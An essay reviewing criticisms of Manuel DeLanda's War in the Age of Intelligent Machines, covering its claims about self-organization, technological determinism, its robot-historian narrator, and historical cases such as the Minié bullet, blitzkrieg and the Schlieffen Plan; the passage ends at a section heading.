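# Criticisms of Manuel DeLanda's War in the Age of Intelligent Machines

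## What does War in the Age of Intelligent Machines argue?

*War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* is a history of warfare and computing by the Mexican-American writer Manuel DeLanda (also spelled De Landa). Zone Books published it in 1991, the year television viewers watched guided bombs hit Iraqi buildings in the Gulf War. DeLanda follows armies from the mobile siege guns of the Renaissance to satellites and battle-management computers, and he uses ideas from chaos theory and the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari to explain how armies changed. In the introduction he adopts the viewpoint of an imagined future robot historian tracing its own ancestry. The main objections to the book are that it treats technology as the main cause of historical change, that its narrator gives human beings a lesser role, that its evidence does not support so broad a history, and that it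 turns Deleuze into a scientific realist, someone who believes that the world and its hidden structures exist independently of minds.

DeLanda held no academic post when he wrote the book. A native of Mexico City, he moved to New York in 1975, studied art, made underground films and wrote 3D software, according to the journalist Erik Davis in *De Landa Destratified*, a 1992 interview for the magazine *Mondo 2000*. He was then earning his living from computer graphics, including some work for advertising. He had already tried out part of the material in a 1986 essay, "Policing the Spectrum", which covers military codebreaking, early hacking and the Turing machine, according to Tom Tyler's *Manuel Delanda Annotated Bibliography*. He later taught at universities and reworked his ideas in other books. *A Thousand Years of Nonlinear History* (1997) extends the same physics to cities, germs and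 languages. *Intensive Science and Virtual Philosophy* (2002) reconstructs Deleuze's account of what exists. *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006) and *Assemblage Theory* (2016) are about assemblages, wholes whose parts interact but keep their independence.

Two of the early reviews were largely favourable. Davis, in the *Voice Literary Supplement* (1992), presented the book as half military history and half popular science. Nick Land, then a philosopher at Warwick University, called it "quite possibly the most theoretically sophisticated concrete history of information technology" in *Machines and Technocultural Complexity* (1995), a review for an academic journal. Will Warner's review in *Technology Review* (1993) was hostile. He thought robot weapons were a good thing if they spared soldiers. DeLanda looked back on the book in *1000 Years of War* (2003), a group interview that Evan Selinger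 organized for the online journal CTHEORY.

### Order without a designer

The argument starts from physics. A liquid at rest or in slow motion is, in DeLanda's description, relatively disordered: its molecules wander about and bump into one another at random. Above a certain speed they begin to move in concert and form intricate patterns, though nobody has arranged them. This is self-organization. DeLanda calls the threshold a singularity, in a passage that Land quotes at length. (The word has nothing to do here with its later use for runaway artificial intelligence.)

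Water flowing very slowly past a thin post shows what happens at such a threshold. What matters is the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of the moving water with its viscosity:

Reynolds number = (density × speed × width of the post) / viscosity

When the number is below about 50, the water behind the post flows in a steady pattern and returns to it after being stirred with a stick. That pattern is an attractor, a state or cycle to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Once a slight increase in speed pushes the number past this threshold, eddies peel off from the left and right of the post in a regular beat. The attractor is now a cycle, because the water returns to this beat when stirred. The change requires only slightly more speed and no new force, so DeLanda treats singularities as features of a system's overall dynamics, not as causes that act on it from outside.

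DeLanda finds the same behaviour in chemistry, where some mixtures oscillate like clocks, and in the growth of living bodies. He told Davis in the *Mondo 2000* interview that the first scientist to observe an oscillating reaction, in the 1950s, could not publish the finding because hardly anyone believed that matter could behave in an orderly way on its own. DeLanda calls all these processes together the machinic phylum, a term he borrows from Deleuze and Guattari, and Davis quotes him defining it as "the overall set of self-organizing processes in the universe."

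In DeLanda's account, people make use of thresholds. A smith learns by trial at what heat a metal melts or hardens, and can use that knowledge without a theory. Gunsmiths found that a bullet flies stably once it spins fast enough. DeLanda thinks a good commander works in the same way, searching by feel for the point at which weapons, men, terrain and supplies combine into a force that fights as a unit. Such points shift with each new weapon and each new kind of recruit, so he rejects the idea of eternal laws of war.

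Drill is DeLanda's clearest military case. He explains the cohesion of a drilled unit as a kind of entrainment, the physicists' term for separate rhythms falling into step, as pendulum clocks on one wall can do. Supply is another case, because an army that lives by plunder reaches a threshold when it has stripped the surrounding country, and then has to keep moving whatever its general would prefer. Weather, geography and economic life have thresholds too. DeLanda concedes in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* that applying nonlinear dynamics to human history is controversial, and that his own extension of self-organization to societies is still an analogy.

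### Four levels of military organization

DeLanda divides an army into weapons, tactics, strategy and logistics, and covers them in that order in the long first chapter. Each level uses what the previous one produces as its parts. Gunsmiths and engineers combine a means of propulsion, a projectile and a way of doing damage into a weapon. Tactics joins weapons and soldiers into formations that can fight a battle. Strategy links battles into a war, and the war to politics and diplomacy. Logistics connects the war to the farms, factories and fuel that keep it going. Land singles out this nesting, which DeLanda compares to eddies inside larger eddies.

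The book argues that a change at a lower level of military organization, such as weaponry, can change the levels above it. Its standard example is the conoidal bullet, a cone-shaped projectile for nineteenth-century rifles. DeLanda told CTHEORY that riflemen with the new ammunition could defeat artillery and force the gunners to take cover. Infantry had to spread out because dense formations were now easy targets, and officers could no longer direct every movement of the scattered soldiers. The new firearms also went with new manufacturing methods. In *Economics, Computers and the War Machine* (1998), an essay that covers some of the same ground, DeLanda traces mass production to French armories of the late eighteenth century and American arsenals of the early nineteenth, where military engineers wanted guns with interchangeable parts. To get them, the engineers replaced the flexible skill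 of the craftsman with fixed routines under constant supervision. Civilian factories later adopted those methods and, in DeLanda's view, a military chain of command with them.

DeLanda's discussion of strategy is mostly about war games. Prussian officers played them on maps, and after the Second World War analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, played them with mathematics. One of the analysts' tools was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to betray. Each player gains more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. Betrayal is the rational move if they play only once. If the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can emerge and last, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed with computer tournaments. The choice of model therefore largely determines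 the answer, and DeLanda holds that RAND's choices favoured conflict. He adds that when people played out political crises at RAND, they looked for compromise and refused to start a nuclear war.

DeLanda also uses two older theorists to sort strategists into camps. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote about friction, meaning fear, bad luck, bad weather, garbled messages and everything else that upsets a plan. His Swiss contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini looked for fixed principles that left most of this out. DeLanda puts the mathematical modellers of the Cold War on Jomini's side.

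### Clockwork, motor and network armies

A rough historical sequence of three "machinic paradigms" cuts across the four levels. Each paradigm is a type of machine that serves as the model for how an army is organized.

DeLanda's example of a clockwork army is that of Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king. A clockwork only passes on motion that someone has put into it, along a path that its maker has fixed. Armies of this type drew on beggars, displaced peasants, convicts and mercenaries, men with no particular loyalty to the state that paid them. Their commanders held them together by drill of the kind that Maurice of Nassau had developed in the Dutch army, which broke the loading and firing of a gun into tiny movements that soldiers repeated until they were automatic. Soldiers drilled this way could carry out a plan but not revise it, so news from the battlefield was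 of little use to them. The king also did not trust his aristocratic officers to make their own decisions. Trained mercenaries were expensive, so he had to be careful to avoid losing them.

A motor produces its own motion. It needs a reservoir and a difference to exploit, such as that between hot and cold in a steam engine. DeLanda takes this scheme from the French philosopher Michel Serres. For Napoleon's army, the reservoir was the population of France. The Revolution had turned subjects into citizens, and the mass conscription of 1793 made huge numbers of them available. The difference was between the French and foreigners. Since these soldiers had a cause, officers could send them out in dispersed groups and shift them between formations. Napoleon could sustain losses that Frederick could not, and he sought battles that destroyed the enemy's army. He also needed much more information,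 which meant scouts, written orders and a staff to funnel the reports to him.

The parts of a network need no physical connection as long as they can communicate. The book's example is the German blitzkrieg, the fast combined attack of the early Second World War, in which radio linked aircraft, tanks, mobile artillery and infantry. DeLanda thinks the equipment would have achieved little if the German command had not also trusted junior officers to act on what they saw.

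### Humans out of the loop

War in the Age of Intelligent Machines mainly argues that what commanders want conflicts with what works. Commanders want certainty, so they pull decisions upward and try to remove human judgment from every stage below them. DeLanda calls this getting humans "out of the loop" that runs from information to decision to action. Drill took judgment away from soldiers, and the arsenals did the same to craftsmen. In the 1950s the Air Force paid to develop numerical control, in which a program runs the machine tool and the factory no longer depends on the machinist's skill.

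Aiming a gun followed the same course. At first it depended on the gunner's skill. Then mathematicians worked out the path of a shell, and offices of women employed as "computers" did the arithmetic on adding machines. Engineers such as Vannevar Bush later built machines that did the calculus with wheels and shafts. Later designs connected the calculating device to radar and put it in the launcher, and the microchip finally made it small enough to fit inside the missile.

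DeLanda argues that this kind of centralization defeats itself. A headquarters seeking certainty asks for more reports, which take time to send and read. When the reports contradict one another, the staff asks for still more to resolve the conflicts. The channels clog, and meanwhile the situation at the front changes. Land quotes the book's conclusion about Vietnam, where the American command pursued total certainty: the bigger the flow of information an operation requires, the more uncertain its result.

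The alternative is to spread the uncertainty out. A commander sets a goal and leaves the means to the people on the spot, who each deal with a small share of the confusion before it can build up at the top. DeLanda calls an effective unit "an island of order in the midst of turmoil", and he means this physically, because whirlpools and similar structures also keep their shape by passing disorder on. He believes supply works the same way, and he contrasts the local initiative of General George Patton's army with the calculations of operations researchers, the scientists who applied mathematics to military planning. Armies reluctantly disperse control when war or competition forces them to, as they did after the conoidal bullet appeared, but DeLanda expects them to use each new technology to take it back.

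Computers make that temptation much stronger. The second chapter of *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* is a history of computing that begins in the 1930s, when the British mathematician Alan Turing conceived of a single machine that could imitate any other, given a table of the other machine's behaviour. The features that matter most to DeLanda are that a program can work on programs, since instructions are themselves data, and that it can branch ("if this, then that") and so change course without waiting for an operator. The transistor and the chip made such machines small enough to put into a weapon. The American military supported both when they were too expensive for the market alone, and in 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for half of transistor development.

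By the 1980s the Pentagon was funding expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and draw conclusions from them. DeLanda fears the moment when such a system stops advising an officer and starts giving orders. He calls the corresponding weapon a predatory machine, one that finds, chooses and attacks human targets by itself. The idea rests on a distinction, set out by Warner, between "smart" weapons such as laser-guided bombs and cruise missiles, whose targets are picked by people, and "intelligent" weapons, which would pick their own. DeLanda offers two early prototypes: BRAVE 3000, a drone that provokes enemy radar stations into switching on and then homes in on one of them, and PROWLER, an unmanned armed vehicle for patrol and attack. He grants that the full version needs "radical new breakthroughs" and may be a long way off, but he believes it is coming because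 the military evidently wants it.

### People working with computers

DeLanda opposes the trend and does not think it is inevitable. The computer is a general-purpose machine, so its military sponsors cannot permanently determine how it is used. His favourite example is the ARPANET, the Defense Department's computer network of 1969 and a forerunner of the internet. Its designers wanted a network that could survive the loss of some of its parts, so it could not depend on a central controller. Instead, each message carries enough information to be routed without one. DeLanda imagines software in the same style, built from small independent programs known as demons, which run when something in their surroundings triggers them. Large numbers of demons would divide up work much as buyers and sellers do in a market, without a master program. The military needs such systems because they can keep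 working under attack, but it dislikes them because they are hard to command.

Engineers can use demons to make a robot independent enough to work without people, or to build screens and programs that respond to a person and extend what that person can do. In his conclusion, quoted in Gareth Branwyn's review for *Street Tech*, DeLanda urges the second use, writing that the methods behind robotic intelligence could also "make the dream of a people-computer partnership a reality." He hopes that networks of personal computers will let people think together in new ways, and he looks to experimenters outside the armed forces to achieve this before the generals settle on a doctrine. He opposes sabotage, writing that releasing viruses would choke processes that could be put to better use. Davis reports that DeLanda meant the book partly to show "the futility of any attempt to dismantle the war machine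 through violence".

Twelve years later, DeLanda gave CTHEORY a practical version of the same advice: soldiers in the field with up-to-the-minute information should have more power to decide than their superiors at the Pentagon. He said he had told a military audience this in person. He would apply the rule to all centralized decision-making, including economic planning, but said social experiments would have to determine how much centralization a society can tolerate.

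## Does the book, with its robot historian, make technology the driver of history?

DeLanda's advice to the Pentagon makes sense only if officers can choose how to use their machines. Some of the language in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* suggests that they cannot. The robot historian treats people as helpers in the evolution of machines, and weapons appear to push armies into new shapes. A reader could easily take this for technological determinism, a term that covers claims of very different strength:

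- Fixed path: machines develop in a set order, by a logic of their own, whatever people want.
- Sufficient cause: a new machine settles by itself how an army or a society will change.
- Constraint and selection: machines make some choices possible and others costly, and armies that choose badly tend to lose.

Few historians would deny that technology constrains what people can do. FPRI's *War and Technology* (2009), an essay from an American foreign policy institute, states that "Technology defines warfare", but its examples are about what technology makes possible. Admiral Nelson could not have commanded a fleet in the age of steam without learning modern science, and air warfare hardly existed before the twentieth century. Commanders still have to decide how to use the technology they have.

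DeLanda's evidence mostly supports constraint and selection. Some of his sentences make stronger claims, and the robot historian makes it easy to read the book as describing a fixed path for history.

### The passages behind the charge

In the best-known passage, on page 3, the robot historian would see humans as little more than "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers", which for a time lacked reproductive organs of its own, and would hardly care that a human put the first motor together. On page 120 DeLanda writes that the military has to disperse control over its networks "just as it was forced by the conoidal bullet" to disperse control in battle. Land quotes both passages with approval.

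The insect image is weaker evidence of determinism than it looks, because insects influence how flowers evolve. Plants that insects ignored left fewer seeds, so flowering plants evolved colours and scents that attract pollinators. By the same reasoning, the people who build, buy and scrap machines help determine which kinds survive. Land connects the image with Deleuze and Guattari's example of the wasp and the orchid, two species that evolve together.

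Davis's full quotation also limits DeLanda's remark about the futility of dismantling the war machine to attempts made "through violence (or levity)", which leaves other methods open. Davis lists the ones DeLanda recommends, among them better interfaces and intelligent networks, and concludes that to win freedom from the machines "we must (and will) follow their lead." The "must" fairly summarizes DeLanda's view that people have to work with the decentralized systems engineers are already building, but Davis added the "will" himself, since DeLanda expects generals to keep resisting. Davis was more careful when he republished the review in 2024, writing that non-human forces had made the move towards autonomous weapons easier "if De Landa is right". Warner, the hostile reviewer, came closer than DeLanda to treating technology's path as fixed, since he thought people would deploy robot weapons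 if they could build them.

Land gives the book an anti-humanist reading, which he means as praise. He thinks DeLanda treats the success or failure of policy as incidental to the history of war, and the emergence of machines as far more basic. When institutions give up central control, Land writes, this "is not the result of intentional human action". He cites page 124, where DeLanda says that, from the point of view of the machinic phylum, human beings are "simply a very complex dynamical system".

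But most of the pressures Land lists, which are the chaos of war, traffic crises, markets, migrations and invasions, are not technologies. A historian can deny that generals control events without believing that weapons do. Land's reading therefore gives much more support to the objection that DeLanda demotes human intentions than to the charge of technological determinism. Land also complains that DeLanda still treats science as partly separate from economic life, although the science of heat developed alongside commercial machinery.

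DeLanda's history of the gun does not follow a fixed path. He traces the cartridge and the barrel to two unrelated crafts, firework-making and bell-casting, and he treats hunting rifles and duelling pistols as separate lines that later converged. He also does not treat the gun as a sole cause. In *Interview with Manuel DeLanda* (1998), published in the online art journal *Switch*, the interviewer quotes his statement that "several feedback loops" linked the growth of armies to that of Western economies. Mobile siege guns, for example, were expensive, which favoured territorial states over cities. States that could pay for them conquered new land, which helped to pay for more guns, so the guns' effect depended heavily on money.

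### The conoidal bullet

Rifles existed long before the conoidal bullet, but they were slow to load because the soldier had to force a tight-fitting ball down the grooved barrel. In 1849 the French officer Claude-Étienne Minié introduced a conoidal bullet with a hollow base. It was narrow enough to drop down the barrel, and when the powder exploded, the base expanded into the grooves, which made the bullet spin. Infantry could now load a rifle about as fast as a smoothbore musket and hit targets much farther away.

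Attitudes also slowed the rifle's acceptance. DeLanda told CTHEORY that soldiers disliked early rifles because their precision encouraged sniping, which seemed dishonourable. In his view, sniping became acceptable only after Napoleon made annihilating the enemy's army the aim of battle.

The bullet alone was not enough to make armies spread out, since those that adopted it did not all do so soon afterwards or in much the same way. In the American Civil War, more than a decade after Minié's design, both sides carried rifle muskets and still fought mostly in close lines. The historian Earl Hess argues in *The Rifle Musket in Civil War Combat* (2008) that the weapon changed that war much less than people often assume. The bullet flew in a high curve, so a soldier who misjudged the distance could shoot over the enemy's heads. Few soldiers had much training in judging distance, and most firing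 took place at ranges not much longer than the old musket's.

Austria even moved in the opposite direction after French bayonet attacks beat its riflemen in Italy in 1859. Its generals decided that shock was more effective than fire and trained their infantry to charge in dense columns, as Geoffrey Wawro describes in *The Austro-Prussian War* (1996). In 1866 Prussian soldiers with faster, breech-loading rifles inflicted heavy losses on those columns. Four years later the Prussian Guard also advanced in close formation, at Saint-Privat, and lost about 8,000 men. The German infantry regulations of 1888 finally made the skirmish line the main fighting formation, but some units still attacked in dense lines in 1914.

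Officers delayed because they gave orders by voice, bugle and example, which worked poorly with men scattered across a field, and because they worried that soldiers who had taken cover would stay there. This fits DeLanda's general view that commanders give up control reluctantly. He also allows for a long transition in his chapter on tactics, since he places the storm trooper, who could fight alone or in a small team, among the intermediate stages between 1820 and 1940.

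So "forced" is too strong, or at least implies too quick a change. The bullet made dense formations more vulnerable, and armies usually dispersed after heavy losses had convinced them to. Land makes a similar point when he says that institutions sacrifice efficiency for uniformity as long as weak competition lets them. The advantage over artillery that DeLanda described to CTHEORY was also short-lived. By 1870 Prussia had rifled steel guns that outranged the French infantry's rifles.

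### Blitzkrieg

The German attack on France in May 1940 is a better test, because both sides had tanks, aircraft and radio. According to Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2005), roughly 2,400 German tanks faced about 4,200 Allied ones, and many of the French tanks had thicker armour and heavier guns. The Germans did have an advantage in communications, because nearly all their tanks carried radio equipment and most French tanks did not.

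That difference in equipment came partly from different ideas about how to fight. French doctrine called for "methodical battle", in which headquarters planned each step and most tanks supported infantry on foot. An army that fights this way has less need for a radio in every tank. German officers learned to pursue a general aim without waiting for detailed orders, a practice older than the tank. At Sedan, French units lost a night waiting for orders to counterattack, while General Heinz Guderian advanced farther from his Meuse crossing than his superiors wanted.

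DeLanda gives a similar explanation, pairing radio with trust in junior officers. He adds that class differences between the armed services were a barrier to combining them, which the turbulence of the Depression helped Germany overcome. His account is one of constraint and selection, in which radio was necessary to coordinate such an attack but not enough to produce one.

The *CTHEORY* interview adds a case where skill mattered more than design. John Mix, one of the interviewers, said that the German combination stopped working when vehicles broke down and their crews had to wait for mechanics, whereas many American soldiers could repair their vehicles with parts from damaged ones. DeLanda agreed with the general point that an army is brittle if only central planners have technical knowledge.

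Frieser's book creates a difficulty for DeLanda's sequence of clockwork, motor and network armies. He argues that Germany had no prewar Blitzkrieg strategy, and that field commanders improvised much of the success that later made the word famous. If he is right, "network" describes how the campaign worked better than it describes what the army had set out to build. DeLanda's treatment of social causes is also open to objection. He presents the French Revolution and the Depression largely as turbulence that armies exploited, and gives less attention to political decisions, such as the Nazi government's decision to rearm at great speed. This neglect of politics is a real weakness, but DeLanda does not offer machines as the cause instead.

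Fear of determinism can also distort history. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), Antoine Bousquet, a scholar of war at the Swedish Defence University, recalls that when he entered the field of international relations, the "anathema" of technological determinism kept his colleagues from studying technical objects in detail, and they wrote about the objects' social construction instead. Bousquet does not discuss DeLanda there, though his own book, *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2009), has a similar sequence of clockwork, engine, computer and network. He holds that society shapes science and machines as much as they shape it, and that old ways of fighting persist beside new ones, as trenches do beside drone swarms in Ukraine. His complaint is a good reason to look closely at bullets and radios, because nobody can explain the slow spread of open formations without knowing how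 a Minié bullet flies.

DeLanda also came to reject the idea of successive ages. He told *Switch* that industrial and information technologies do not begin new eras, because they only add to what already exists and interact with it.

### The robot historian as narrator

The robot historian does have uses. DeLanda writes that a human historian might ask how people assembled clockworks and motors, while the robot would focus more on how these machines affected human evolution. It would notice, for example, that people pictured the world as a system of cogs and wheels when clockwork was the dominant technology. The viewpoint also lets DeLanda follow a single task, such as aiming a gun, from the gunner to the microchip without recounting each inventor's life.

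But DeLanda's robot historians are "committed to tracing the various technological lineages that gave rise to their species". This biases the choice of evidence, because a history that works backwards from the robot leaves out abandoned projects and machines that led elsewhere. The line that remains looks more inevitable than it did at the time. The historian Herbert Butterfield criticized political histories for a similar fault in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The insect passage has this problem too, because it assumes that machines will one day reproduce without us.

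DeLanda departs from the robot's interests when he argues for a partnership between people and computers. A robot looking only for its own ancestors would have little reason to include that argument, which is less deterministic than the book's framing as a robot's history.

The narrator may also be a human in disguise. *Some Remarks on the Legacy of Madame Francine Descartes* (Pettman, 2017) turns DeLanda's robot historian into satire. In it, a robot gives a lecture commemorating the philosopher René Descartes's mechanical daughter, whom superstitious sailors supposedly threw into the sea. The robot boasts of its descent from the first Roomba vacuum cleaner. It mocks humans for taking credit for inventions that, it insists, machines whispered into their ears, and it says neither Jacquard nor Henry Ford deserves any credit. It quotes DeLanda's remark that the conoidal bullet "lived a life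 of its own", and says that robots no longer speak of technological determinism and prefer to call themselves "particularly determined technologies".

The joke works because the robot behaves like a proud human historian. It wants a founder and a family tree, and it attributes the great inventor's intentions to the machine. Pettman's piece is comedy, and DeLanda's book never claims that looms whisper, but the piece shows that changing the narrator is not enough to remove human vanity from history.

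The choice of narrator is also in tension with DeLanda's plea to keep people in the loop, since the robot can exist only if machines have become independent, which is the outcome he wants to prevent. Branwyn resolves this by treating the opening as a "chilling scenario", and the book does work as a warning if read that way, but the robot has no reason to regret what happened. The *Dreamflesh* review says DeLanda's judgments come only in the final pages. That is a little unfair, since he criticizes centralized command from the first chapter on, but a reader could read much of the book without being sure whose side the narrator is on.

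### DeLanda's replies

DeLanda weakened the insect image soon after the book appeared. In the 1992 *Mondo 2000* interview, he said that humans "might just be insects pollinating machines" while speculating about whether consciousness could pass from living things into silicon. He also rejected the idea of a ladder of progress from rocks to life to higher minds. He preferred to think of layers that accumulate, and said he did not believe in a "progressive logic of human history". This view is incompatible with a fixed path. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark in the same interview that machines lack reproductive organs "right now", which seems to imply that they will acquire them.

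DeLanda has a better defence in his physics. He told *Switch* that an attractor traps a system in a completely deterministic way, but that attractors come in groups, so a system always has "alternative destinies". In the 1992 interview he said that prediction fails near a bifurcation, where the smallest fluctuation can tip a system from one pattern to another. If armies behave like this, a single decision could matter a great deal at such a moment. Asked whether Napoleon was a strategist or a pawn of technology, for example, DeLanda called him a "necessary catalyst" for processes that did not depend on him but could not combine into a new kind of army without him. This leaves more room for individuals than Davis's summary of the book, in which "great men" are at best catalysts. But the comparison with physics is still an analogy, and DeLanda has no measurements to show that France in the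 1790s was near a bifurcation in the physicist's sense.

In 2003 Srikanth Mallavarapu, another of the *CTHEORY* interviewers, asked DeLanda whether people could use theories of self-organization to justify militarization. DeLanda answered that the danger begins when people who do not go to war make the decisions, and that the soldiers who do the killing and dying are never so careless. His answer may be too generous to soldiers, but it treats who decides as important, which a determinist would have no reason to do.

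In the same interview, the philosopher of technology Don Ihde asked why anyone would want a "post-human" position, and whether one was possible, since scientists have to state their claims in language or show them in images that people can perceive. DeLanda replied that he had always found the word "very silly" and never used it. He objected to treating the human scale of observation as the measure of what is real. As an example, he described a film-maker recording events too slow or too fast for the eye, by shooting one frame an hour of a budding flower or hundreds a second of a bullet hitting its target. Ihde pointed out that the film works by translating those events into something people can see. DeLanda answered that the events happen whether or not anyone sees them.

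Ihde and DeLanda are both right, but about different things. Ihde's point applies to the robot historian, which can only ever be a translation for human readers. DeLanda's point justifies looking at changes that take centuries, such as the movement of skill from gunners into machines, but it does not justify leaving decisions out. In 1992 he had imagined an observer so slow that it could watch the Himalayas rise and "wouldn't even see us". Such an observer would also miss every order given at Sedan, even though those orders affected the result.

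DeLanda did not use the robot again in *A Thousand Years of Nonlinear History*, which tells the same millennium three times, from the point of view of rocks, then of germs and plants, then of linguistic norms. When *Switch* asked whether he had meant the robot to undermine a deterministic view of history, he described these viewpoints as a similar device for getting away from a human-centred, "let alone Eurocentric", view of the past. That did not quite answer the question, but the new arrangement does avoid the worst problem with the robot, because each account runs from the year 1000 to the present and none has a descendant in the future looking back for its ancestors. Tyler lists an unpublished lecture from the following year called "History without Essentialism and Teleology". Teleology means explaining events by the end they lead to.

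## How well do its historical evidence and forecasts hold up?

The history in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* has to be accurate even though a robot historian narrates it. Most of it comes from other scholars' published work. In *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, the 2007 doctoral thesis that was the basis for his later book, Bousquet identifies two main sources. DeLanda takes his analysis of centralized and decentralized command from the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld, and his sequence of clockwork, motor and network from Michel Serres's writings on the history of science.

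Van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) compares how armies have coped with uncertainty, from Napoleon's at Jena in 1806 to the American forces in Vietnam. It concludes that armies usually did better when they let lower ranks decide. DeLanda's verdict on Vietnam is close to van Creveld's, and his contrast between General Patton and the supply planners goes back to van Creveld's earlier *Supplying War* (1977). These cases already supported van Creveld's thesis when DeLanda borrowed them, so they add little independent evidence for it, though it is reasonable for a broad survey to rely on a good historian. A stricter test would also require looking for armies that decentralized and lost.

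DeLanda's debt to Serres causes a different problem. Serres's scheme describes sciences and machines, and armies do not always fit it. DeLanda's "network" covers both the German tank columns of 1940, whose officers used radio to act on their own judgment, and the Pentagon's computer networks, which he expected headquarters to use to take back control. Bousquet separates the two. His "cybernetic" warfare, modelled on the computer, relies on constant feedback to a central command, and he treats Vietnam as its great failure. His "chaoplexic" warfare, a word that joins chaos and complexity, is modelled on the network and favours decentralization. Bousquet's distinction fits the Cold War better, because more communication in that period often meant less freedom for people in the field.

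Davis, a journalist, praised the book's "careful research", and Land, a philosopher, praised its handling of concrete history, but neither compared its accounts of campaigns with the specialist literature. Bousquet's short assessment comes closest to a judgment by a scholar of war. He treats the book as an important reference point for his own work and disputes none of its facts.

### Warner's review

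Warner wanted to learn how computers and robots work, and complained that DeLanda instead took him on "wide orbits through history". He found the prose "larded with jargon" and could not see the point of long stretches. These are complaints about style, on which the other reviewers disagree. Davis also disliked the digressions and thought the writing about as elegant as an instruction manual, but he admired DeLanda for combining theories without lapsing into jargon. Land noticed some repetition, but thought the repeated points deserved it.

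Warner's political objection is more serious. He begins with a remark by Menachem Begin, later prime minister of Israel, that threatened empires are prepared to sacrifice their noncommissioned officers. Warner hopes that robots will spare even them. He writes that DeLanda never weighs the risks of armed robots against the greater risks of sending "flesh-and-blood soldiers over the top". He accuses DeLanda of "knee-jerk antipathy toward the military" and of overusing the word "predatory". He also thinks DeLanda treats peace as the alternative to high-tech war, when experience shows that people without advanced weapons fight with cruder ones.

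The charge of antipathy is hard to reconcile with DeLanda's admiration for well-led units. Tyler also lists a talk on singularities and military theory that DeLanda gave in 1998 at the US Army's school for advanced military studies at Fort Leavenworth. But the missing comparison is a real gap, because anyone who opposes robot weapons should consider how many soldiers they might save and explain why that is not enough. Warner's own comparison is also incomplete. He concedes that a war with little bloodshed "on our side at least" could tempt a country to fight recklessly, but he does not count the people on the other side.

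Warner also uses one of DeLanda's own sources against him. DeLanda quotes the zoologist Richard Dawkins on the "arms race" between species, in which claws and armour, or camouflage and eyesight, drive each other's improvement. Warner infers that weapons may continue evolution by other means, and that intelligent ones may be inevitable. Even if Warner is right about the resemblance, it is no reason to welcome intelligent weapons.

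Warner's one technical point is a good one. DeLanda had conceded that predatory machines would need breakthroughs, and Warner specified which. Computers could already reason fairly well about situations described to them, but they could not pick out what mattered in battlefield video. He therefore thought the radar-hunting drone BRAVE 3000 was more likely to succeed than the ground vehicle PROWLER. He still expected some version of both, because managers settle for what engineers find possible. PROWLER, for example, could patrol a perimeter even though it might never master a battlefield.

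### The Schlieffen Plan

None of these reviewers tested DeLanda's history against particular episodes. Later scholarship makes this possible for the Schlieffen Plan, the German plan to defeat France quickly by sweeping through Belgium and then turn on Russia. DeLanda groups the elder Helmuth von Moltke, who led the General Staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870, with Clausewitz, and Alfred von Schlieffen, its chief from 1891 to 1905, with Jomini. He thus treats Schlieffen as a strategist who leaves out friction.

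Eight years after DeLanda's book, the historian Terence Zuber argued that the Schlieffen Plan had never been Germany's war plan. In his memorandum of 1905–06, Schlieffen assigned tasks to divisions that the army did not have, and Zuber took this as a sign that Schlieffen was arguing for a larger army. In Zuber's view, German officers invented the legend of a perfect plan after the war so they could blame the younger Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, for spoiling it.

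Hew Strachan, a leading historian of the war, largely accepted Zuber's argument, but others, including Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and Gerhard Gross, rejected it. Gross used further German planning documents to argue that the plan was real. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) also describes it as a detailed plan for deployment and attack. DeLanda therefore had reasonable grounds for treating it as a real plan.

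It is less clear that the planning was rigid. Holmes pointed out that the memorandum calls for the long march around Paris only if the French could not be beaten sooner. German commanders also disagreed about whether a short war was possible, and the younger Moltke came to expect a long one, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*.

The plan also did not force Germany into war. Hamilton and Herwig, in *War Planning 1914*, note that five of the six major European powers began the war broadly as planned, so Germany was not unusual in following its plan. Herwig's *The Marne, 1914* (2009), as quoted on the blog *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), adds that no government cited an unstoppable military timetable when it decided to fight. Civilian leaders weighed their options and chose war, and the deployment plans took effect afterwards.

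The 1914 campaign is awkward for DeLanda's argument. The younger Moltke directed seven armies in the west from distant headquarters and gave their commanders a lot of freedom. One commander, Alexander von Kluck, turned his army east of Paris, and a gap later opened between it and the neighbouring German army. French and British troops advanced into the gap in September, and the Germans retreated. Loose control, bad communications and the plan's demands on exhausted men all contributed to the defeat. DeLanda could answer that he recommends local initiative within a shared plan. But Moltke misjudged how much initiative to allow, and DeLanda has no way to work that out in advance.

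### Colossus

In a 1992 review, Davis writes that many people consider "Alan Turing's Colossus" the first computer, which wrongly credits the machine to Turing. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, designed Colossus in 1943 with contributions from Turing, according to Giacaglia's *Making Things Think*. Turing was the main inventor of the Bombe, an earlier electromechanical device for breaking the Enigma cipher. Colossus attacked a different cipher and belonged to a different section of the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, the Newmanry. Major parts of its history remained classified until the twenty-first century, according to CrimeReads, so a reviewer in 1992 could easily confuse the two machines.

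The mistake should not count against DeLanda, whose chapter on hardware credits F. C. Williams with building the first computer in 1948. Williams built that machine, the Manchester "Baby", with Tom Kilburn and Geoff Tootill. It held its program in the same electronic memory as its data, whereas operators set up Colossus with plugs and switches. DeLanda's history centres on Turing's idea that instructions are data, so 1948 is a sensible starting point. A history of large-scale electronic calculation could reasonably start with Colossus instead. DeLanda does leave out Williams's colleagues, which is slightly inconsistent with the book's tendency to play down great inventors.

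### Attractors without measurements

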